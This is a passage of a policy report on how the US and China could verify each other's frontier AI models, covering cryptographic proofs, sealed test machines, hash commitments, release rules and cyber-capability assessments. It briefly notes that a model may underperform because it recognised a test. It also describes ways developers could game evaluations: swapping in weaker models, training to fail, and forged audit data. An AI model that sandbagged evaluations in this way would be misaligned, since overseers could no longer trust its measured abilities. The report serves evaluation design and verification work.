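A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret data behind it. A developer could run a model on its own machines and prove that a particular set of weights, which it had committed to earlier, gave a particular answer to a particular question. The checking side could verify the proof on an ordinary computer. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, and the weights would never leave the developer's machines. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants tests that others can repeat, points out that cryptography can already prove such facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data.

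The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). If proving time keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need about 8,030 seconds.

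A test of 1,000 attempts, each a million tokens long, would contain about 490,000 stretches of 2,048 tokens. Proving them all would take one chip about 124 years, or 1,000 chips about a month and a half. The actual time would be longer, because a model working on a long task also has to process all the earlier tokens.

Spot checks take much less computing. If the checking side picks 300 stretches at random and every proof is correct, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stretches are false. This would take one chip about 28 days. But a developer could turn a success into a failure by changing a single stretch in each attempt, or about 0.2% of the total, and 300 checks would catch this less than half the time. Using 1,500 checks would catch it about 95% of the time and take roughly 140 chip-days, which any large AI company could supply.

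*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a preprint from March 2026, describes a method that needs less computation because it checks only a few random parts of each calculation. Its guarantee is weaker, since it detects a wrong model only if that model behaves substantially differently from the right one. The paper also describes a version for two servers, at least one of which must be honest. This could suit two rivals who each run a server, though both servers would need the model.

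Existing proofs also use whole numbers, so they only approximate the rounded arithmetic of AI chips, and most reveal the model's architecture. A more serious problem for a test between rivals is that the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them, even though the proofs hide the weights from the checking side. A proof could therefore replace the sealed room for questions that are not secret, such as those from public benchmarks. For secret questions about biological weapons, the two sides would still need an enclosure or cryptography that takes far more computation.

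A proof also cannot show that testers asked good questions, or that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers wrote together for the Safe AI Forum, discusses three approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It treats them as complementary and notes that some mechanisms are more mature than others. A test of a closed model could combine all three. Inspectors could oversee the site, the sealed room would be the infrastructure, and the developer could supply proofs for any part of the test that didn't involve secret questions.

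### What a neutral location still adds

The location of a sealed machine matters to secrecy because real enclosures can fail, and the location determines who has the time and privacy to break in. If the enclosure were perfect, the developer could keep the machine in its own basement and still not learn the questions.

Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that spies reach the machine at a neutral centre in 6% of tests, and that the enclosure defeats them five times out of six. The chance of compromise then falls to 1%. If remote queries carry a 0.5% risk of losing the weights, moving the weights to the neutral centre would double that risk instead of multiplying it by twelve.

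If the same machine were in the developer's building, the weights wouldn't travel, so the risk to them would hardly change, but the developer could reach the machine at any time. If the developer tried to break in and the enclosure failed one time in six, the questions would leak in about 17% of tests, compared with 1% at the neutral centre. With an enclosure that failed once in 100 attempts, the figures would be 1% and 0.06%. The neutral site would still be safer for the questions, but the difference might not justify sending the weights abroad.

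Cankaya prefers a test room inside each developer's own facility, so that the developer's secrets never leave it, even in encrypted form, but accepts that more rooms mean more places that could leak. Harack and colleagues prefer neutral territory because each side would suspect a machine on the other's soil. The checking side has the stronger reason to insist on a neutral site, since a developer who broke into the machine could read the questions and change the score.

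Location also matters because the government that controls the site can stop a test, however secure the computing system is. A neutral host's legal promises would therefore still matter, but it would have less to gain than a rival would from stopping a test that was going badly for one side. Harack and colleagues suggest several centres in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

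## Proving which model was tested and limiting what the result reveals

A sealed machine can protect the developer's secrets and still test the wrong model, because the developer chooses which file to load. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. If it submits the right one, the result gives the rival power intelligence about that model, because the intermediary has agreed to pass the result on.

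### Fixing the model before the test

A developer can commit to a model in advance by handing over its hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file. One such formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a string that begins with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins with 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's trillion weights would also give a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same string.

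Suppose a Chinese company gives both governments a hash of its model's weights in March, and in May the sealed machine loads the weights and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the company has not swapped the weights since March. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes the hash once, at startup, and ties every later answer to it.

With a plain hash, an American agency that had stolen a copy of the model could hash that copy and find out whether it was the current version. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the sealed machine. The commitment then hides the file and binds the company to it, the two properties that *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) requires.

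But a matching hash does not show which model the company uses. The company could have committed to a weak model in March and kept a stronger one for its customers or the army. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose comparing the hash from the test with hashes from the data centres that run the model and from the training run that produced it. This depends on attestation by chips in the company's own buildings. In November 2024 they thought the technique was one to four years away. Amodo lists it among the claims engineers are still working to make provable.

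With such chips in place, inspectors would not have to check every server. If 5% of the declared servers ran a different model, checking 60 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. These checks would not cover data centres that the developer had not declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence services could look for signs of stronger models in use, but they expect cyber operations to be among the hardest uses to detect.

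A checking side that cannot enter the data centre could buy access to the public service and compare its answers with the tested model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is unreliable because a dishonest provider can recognise test queries or mix answers from two models. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs only text from the service, but the auditor must also have the advertised model's weights for comparison. For a closed model, the sealed machine would have to make the comparison. Detection is hardest when the provider substitutes another model for only a small share of requests. These methods cannot check a military model that has no public service.

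### One name, several models

The tested model can differ from the one in use even if the developer doesn't cheat. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to appeal to human preferences, according to The Decoder (2025).

A model's capabilities can change while its name stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks, one against a company network and one against an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete the control system attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that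 a later version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the control system attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but a government that had seen only the first results would have underestimated the later version.

Any further training, or fine-tuning, changes the hash, even if it only corrects a harmless fault. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, so that a developer could show that a new version is a slightly altered copy of the tested one. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. A testing agreement would be safer if it required a new test after any change except a few listed kinds.

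The hash of the weights also leaves out the software around the model. The same weights can do more with better hacking tools or instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that a public agency sign and publish a list of hashes covering the model, the scoring rules, the instructions and the software before it assesses any applications. Rival governments could file such a list privately, and then neither could change the scoring rules after seeing a result.

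Computing budgets matter just as much, and no hash covers them. AISI measures a model's ability partly by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks the model reliably completes. Raising the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that time from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the leading models, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. No model completed the simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low score with a small budget is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do, and a model that passes this year could fail next year because computing has become cheaper. A hash also cannot reveal whether a model underperformed because its developer trained it to or because it recognised the test.

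### Who may see the questions

The developer should commit to its model before it can learn anything about the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers forged training data to build a model that scored above 99% on the auditor's data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Even an honest record of the training would have looked normal. Cryptography could prove that the audited model was the one in use, and the certificate would still be misleading. Six of the nine certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their experiments concerned properties such as accuracy and fairness, so they do not show how easily a developer could hide hacking ability. In both cases, though, the remedy is for the tester to use fresh questions and not reuse them once the developer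 has learned them.

A recent trial came close to what two rivals would need. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tested its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, inside a protected Nvidia chip. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, handled the questions without seeing the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test, using its own private questions about harmful content. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that in the earlier trial with Anthropic, both the model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public.

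Two rival powers could not accept this arrangement as it stands. The machine was in Google's own cloud, a Google service checked the attestation, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers to score them. Between rivals, a program inside the machine would have to score the answers, or they would leak. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than computing does. The agreements and reviews would take longer between Washington and Beijing.

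The checking side should write most of the questions, since it knows what it fears. The developer does not need to see them if only a score can leave the machine, but it does need to be sure that they are fair. A few specialists from third countries could check this.

### Bits and what they are worth

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a test has *k* possible outcomes with probabilities *p*, the average information in its result is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the outcomes. This is largest when every outcome has probability 1/*k*, so a release carries at most

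log₂ *k* bits

A pass-or-fail result for each of 20 hazards allows 2²⁰ possible outcomes, about a million, and carries at most 20 bits of information. A score from 1 to 100 for each allows 100²⁰ outcomes and carries at most about 133 bits. Every visible difference counts as an outcome, so if the operator can also declare each test invalid, the pass-or-fail limit rises to about 32 bits. The time at which the result arrives can add more.

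A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle its weights out in a score sheet. But 133 bits is enough to hold a 128-bit encryption key, a common length. If a flaw in the test program let somebody hide the key in the scores, a thief who already had the encrypted weights could decrypt them. Twenty pass-or-fail results hold at most 20 bits, so they could not carry the key in one test.

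The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) measures usefulness with a gain function, which assigns a value to each action an adversary could take for each possible secret. In an invented example, Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that an American model can break into its power grid, and assumes that Washington would use it if so. Strengthening the grid costs 20 units, and a successful attack costs 100. Without a test, Beijing would do nothing, because its expected loss of 10 units is less than the cost of strengthening the grid. With a perfectly reliable test, it would strengthen the grid only if the model was dangerous, for an expected cost of 2 units. The result is therefore worth 8 units to Beijing, although it carries less than half a bit on average.

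A result about the model's poetry could contain as many bits as one about cyberattack and have no military value. Even a single bit about cyberattack could reveal whether a rival has a weapon. Release rules cannot entirely remove the military value of such a result, because the same information gives the checking side the assurance it wanted.

### Choosing what to release

| Rule | Most bits for 20 hazards | What the checking side learns | Main drawback |
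|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 20 | Which limits the model exceeds | No warning that a model is just below a limit |
| Scores from 1 to 100 | About 133 | How far the model is from each limit | The scores can guide a rival's own research |
| Result to the owner only | None directly | Only what the owner chooses to share | The owner may share only good results |
| Simultaneous exchange | 20 or 133 for each model | The rival's result, at the moment its own goes out | One invalid test can hold up both results |

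The security company Irregular publishes detail that a rival would want. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none of the elite ones. A foreign developer can see from these scores roughly where the model's ability ends. Publishing them does little harm when the model is public, since a rival could buy access and run similar tests. Two governments testing an unreleased model would do better to release only whether it passed.

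Giving the result only to the owner lets a company repair its model quietly, but it provides little lasting secrecy. If companies that pass usually show their certificates, a rival will assume that a silent company has failed.

Simultaneous exchange suits a reciprocal deal. The operator locks both results away, checks that both are complete, and releases them together, so neither side can see the other's result and then withhold its own. The operator could instead release only a single bit indicating whether both models passed. But if Washington already knew that its own model had passed, it could infer from a "no" that the Chinese model had failed.

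Someone also has to decide what counts as failing. OpenAI sets its own "Critical" limit for cyberattack, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A rival would ask how many systems count as "many", and why the developer should decide. Both governments will know roughly how their own models perform, so each will be tempted to propose a limit that its own model just passes. Applying one limit to both models weakens that temptation, because a lenient limit also lets the rival's model through. The governments could also define the limit relative to a particular open-weight model, which both could test at home.

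Repeated tests can undo a careful release rule. If the checking side may choose a new limit each time, it can find a score between 1 and 100 with seven pass-or-fail tests, because each test halves the remaining range and 2⁷ is 128. The developer can also exploit repetition, since a model with a 30% chance of passing by luck on each try has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Trask and colleagues note that a leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and then published the best one. The agreement should therefore fix the limit, allow one test and one appeal for each version, and count every model the developer submits.

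### Settling a dispute without opening the model

A side that dislikes a result may claim that the machine miscalculated. The machine can keep an encrypted record of its intermediate steps, and a second protected machine can repeat some of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which matching hashes show that nobody has altered the record. The recalculated numbers need to agree only within a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. The spot checks in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead follow a random path from the model's output back to its input, testing each calculation along the way.

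These checks cannot show whether the questions were fair or the scoring rules sensible. The third-country specialists could judge that by examining the test itself, without access to the weights. If they found a fault, the operator would run the appeal with fresh questions that the checking side had committed to at the start.

### A cyber test from start to finish

Suppose Beijing wants to know whether an unreleased, closed American model would give serious help with a cyberattack, and Washington will get the same test of a Chinese model. Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad aims like this into concrete, checkable claims. Here the claim could be that the model rarely takes over a well-defended company network unaided. A model that can do so would help almost any attacker. The test would not measure the help a less capable model might still give a skilled hacker, which would require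 human volunteers working with and without the model.

AISI's newest practice network, Zero Energy, is a good template. It has no deliberately planted way in, and AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and took 15.4 hours. For GPT-6 Astra it cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. At a neutral site, a similar test could go like this:

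1. The governments agree on 20 attempts, with a computing budget of about $1,000 each. The model fails if it takes over the network at least twice. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would wrongly pass in about 2% of tests, and one that succeeds 2% of the time would wrongly fail in about 6%.
2. The American company commits to its weights and agent software. Beijing commits to two practice networks, and the operator picks one by lot and keeps the other for an appeal.
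3. The sealed machine loads the weights and checks the hash. Inspectors compare it with the hashes from a sample of the company's servers. If they cannot do this, the certificate covers only "the submitted model".
4. An approved program inside the machine retrains the model to remove its refusals and records the new hash. This ties the version under test to the one the company uses.
5. An open-weight model that both sides know attempts the network first, along with a much easier one. If it breaks into the hard network or fails on the easy one, the operator stops and looks for a fault.
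6. The American model makes its 20 attempts, with no connection to the outside world, and a program counts the successes.
7. At a fixed hour a week later, both governments receive the result, which is pass, fail or invalid, with the hash and the computing budget. They do not receive the number of successes or the running times.

The result has three possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The records of the attempts are much more dangerous. AISI's models carried out original security research, so the record of a successful run may contain a working attack on software that people use. The operator should keep these records encrypted until the appeal period ends and then destroy them. Any flaws in real software would then go unreported unless the governments had agreed on a way to notify the manufacturers.

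If the model failed, the American company might suspect a mistake in the network. This would be reasonable, because a setup error in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The specialists would examine the network's settings, and if they found an error, the operator would use the second network. The result of that appeal would be final. A test that the company interrupted would count as a failure.

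A failure would show Beijing that the model, with its safeguards off, can break into a network like this one. AISI also disabled the safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with them on. A pass would mean that one set of weights, with particular tools and a $1,000 budget, rarely broke into one network. A pass should expire after a few months, because better tools and cheaper computing could make the same weights more dangerous.

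## Testing without an intermediary

Washington and Beijing could also test each other's models without a neutral site. Each government could test its own models and report the results, let the other query its models over a network, or invite the other's testers in. If a model's weights are public, a government can download them, which is how the United States tests Chinese models.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

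CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its mandate covers the systems of "adversaries", including possible back doors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out this mandate under the center's new name. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025, starting with DeepSeek's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a detailed example of testing without an intermediary. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the model's weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and published the results in July. It never queried Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not read the questions, some of which were private. When weights are public, the two sides therefore don't have to choose between exposing the model and exposing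 the questions, as they usually would.

The main cyber test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The table compares GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
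| ExploitBench (attacks on browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models on science questions but was far behind on hacking and software. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required it to build an attack. CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals, so misuse could be easier than these results suggest.

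CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission, but it used information that Z.ai had published. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark results. It also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. A developer that wanted its model to look weak could withhold such advice.

UK AISI and CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, publishing *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never managed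 to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

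NIST has since assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, report that NIST considers Z.ai's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also say an American developer found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. If so, Z.ai closed most of the gap on ExploitBench with one new model, and CAISI's July results were out of date within two months.

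### What China cannot do in return

Chinese officials cannot download Claude or GPT. They can download American open-weight models, but the House investigators concede that none of these competes with Chinese open-weight models at the price and performance customers want. Testing the American open-weight models would reveal little about the strongest American models.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. A Chinese institute could use the public versions through foreign accounts, but this would violate the companies' terms, and the safeguards would still be on. CAISI tested the American models in the table with their external filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. Chinese officials can read those scores, but the American government produced them.

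This asymmetry makes a reciprocal deal unattractive to Washington. Washington would have to give China access to closed American models in return for access to Chinese models, most of which it can already download. The deal would be worth more if it also covered models that Chinese companies or the army have not released.

Beijing may soon reduce the asymmetry. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits could also cover unreleased models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). Both reports rely on Reuters' anonymous sources. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights after those talks. In late November, the House investigators wrote only that Beijing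 had "reportedly considered" restrictions. The export-control list that two ministries proposed in November could be used to impose them if it covers weights.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, CAISI could keep testing any weights it had already downloaded, but it would soon learn little from them about China's best models. UK AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Without new weights to download, Washington would have to ask for access, as Beijing does now, and a reciprocal deal would become a fairer exchange. But Beijing would probably restrict publication only if relations were getting worse, which would make any deal harder to reach.

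### Remote testing

A remote test gives reasonable assurance about a model's safeguards. A Chinese team could ask the public version of an American model for help with a pathogen and see whether it refused. The team would need only customer access. It would reveal its questions to the model's developer, but neither side would have to share model weights.

Measuring what the model could do without its safeguards is riskier for the developer. CAISI does this through the developers' cloud services with the filters off. If a Chinese institute had the same access, it would briefly have an unfiltered American hacking tool. It could hide a real program with no known flaws among the practice targets and keep any flaws the model found. The developer could read the logs, but might not recognise the program or see the danger until the model had answered.

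The developer could prevent this by allowing only public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, whose flaws are already known. It could then train the model on those tasks, or train it to do badly on them. Remote testing is therefore better for checking refusals than for finding out how dangerous an unreleased model is.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union tried visiting each other's nuclear tests in 1988. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. The United States wanted to measure explosions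 at the test site, while the Soviet Union preferred seismology.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried two methods of measuring the power of a nuclear explosion at both test sites. Soviet scientists took part in an American test in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists took part in a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists worked out the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Seismic stations in both countries recorded the same two explosions, so the scientists could compare the methods.

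The experiment helped the governments agree on how to measure, which they had failed to do for 14 years. In June 1990 they signed a new protocol that allowed both methods. It also let the country being inspected fit the cables with devices that prevented them from picking up other information about the weapon. The treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the treaty.

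Visits to an AI company would be harder to make safe. The cable measured one quantity and the explosion destroyed the bomb, whereas a model survives its test and a visitor could copy it. Visits could provide more assurance than remote queries, because the visitors would have white-box access. But they would be using the developer's machines, so the developer could still read their questions or load a different model. Each side would also see the other's buildings, staff and working methods.

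The two governments could copy the comparison of methods without any visits, by having CAISI and a Chinese institute each test GLM-5.2 using the same procedure and compare their scores. CAISI has reported two ExploitBench scores for that model, 21.4% in its own assessment and 24% in a joint assessment with the British institute. Measuring how much such scores normally vary would help the governments avoid mistaking an ordinary difference for cheating when they later tested a closed model.

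### Parallel testing and self-reported results

Comparing methods in this way would also be a first step towards parallel testing, in which each state tests its own closed models by a shared method and sends the other a summary. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues for a looser version called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share information about new threats and how to test for dangerous abilities, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

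The main attraction is that neither side has to hand over a model. Each could also learn from the other, since the United States has more experience with frontier safety research and China has more experience running mandatory registration and testing. Sheehan accepts that explaining how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to build it. The proposed rule is to favour techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If even that seemed too risky, officials could discuss broader approaches to testing.

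Bucknall and colleagues' preference for shared protocols supports the same starting point. A protocol can specify how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use and whether the testers must first remove its refusals, without including any test questions. A shared protocol would also make the summaries easier to compare.

The objection is that a rival has no reason to believe a reassuring summary. GLM-5.2 shows how far a developer's account can differ from an outsider's even if nobody lies. Z.ai cited standard benchmarks to place the model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark whose questions CAISI keeps private. Z.ai published no results on the model's cyberattack ability. CAISI could correct the coding claim and supply the missing cyberattack results because it had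 the model's weights. Beijing could not do the same for a closed American model if it had only a summary.

Sheehan agrees that American officials could not take China's word that it was testing for a danger, but argues that officials can learn from detailed talks whether the other side understands the danger and has worked to prevent it. That is useful information about a government but weak evidence about a particular model, because a government that understands a danger well may also know how to hide it.

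Each government would more readily believe the other's report that a model had failed a test than a report that one had passed. A government usually gains little by telling a rival that its own model is unsafe, although it might exaggerate a model's hacking ability to deter an attack. Parallel testing could therefore help the two governments warn each other about unsafe models, even if neither trusted the other's passing results.

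A shared method would also leave out the most important American cyber test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that an executive order in June 2026 created a classified benchmark for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release. Officials classified the benchmark partly because its thresholds could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace, so they would not share it with Beijing. They could share unclassified tests, but China would know the more serious ones were missing.

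### China's missing evaluator

China has no official body that could easily act as CAISI's counterpart. Asia Society concludes that Beijing lacks an empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data, requires security assessments before companies launch AI services, but its authority centres on controlling information. Other ministries handle industry, policing and intelligence, and none has both authority over all these areas and expertise in testing frontier models.

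The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is the body that foreigners most often compare with CAISI. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a framework for managing frontier risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also a member, but it is on the US Entity List, which would make cooperation awkward.

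These institutes may have the skill, but Asia Society finds no sign that they work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones, or that they can test models under classified conditions. A Chinese institute that couldn't get a company's strongest model would have little to report in a summary. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, does provide a common vocabulary. It grades risks and covers cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control.

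The United States is better equipped for testing, but its arrangements are also unsettled. CAISI has the expertise but cannot order a company to submit a model or stop a release. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The two countries held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because they were staffed by generalists from institutions that lacked the technical capacity or the authority to deal with frontier models.

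Even with an intermediary, China would need people who could write good questions, check the test program and explain the result to its leaders. It could appoint a small team from CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for one agreed test, which would be quicker than creating a new agency. The team would need written authority to obtain a model from a company and to speak for the government about the result.

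### When an intermediary adds something

The checking side can test a model with public weights on its own computers, without sharing its questions. There are no secret weights to protect, so an intermediary would only add cost and another place where the questions could leak. For a closed model already on sale, a remote test is enough if the questions are not secret and the aim is to check that the model refuses dangerous requests.

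The case for an intermediary is strongest when a rival wants to test a closed, unreleased model with secret questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the rival received only a summary, it would have to trust the developer. Remote queries or a visit would expose the questions, and remote queries would also let the rival use an unfiltered model. A neutral site with a sealed machine could avoid these problems, but the developer's government would have to want the rival's result enough to accept the extra risk to the weights.

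Biological and nuclear questions may be easier to start with than cyber ones. Asia Society points out that neither government wants other countries or groups to gain the means to make biological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are different because each government uses them against the other.

The political conditions for using a neutral host are narrow. Relations have to be good enough for both governments to agree on a test and send a model abroad, but if each were willing to let the other's engineers into its leading laboratories, visits might be sufficient. Both sides also need a closed model that the other wants tested. While Chinese companies keep publishing their strongest models, Washington has little reason to offer an American one in exchange. It would have more reason if Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese models, or if American intelligence found that a Chinese developer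 was holding back a much stronger one.
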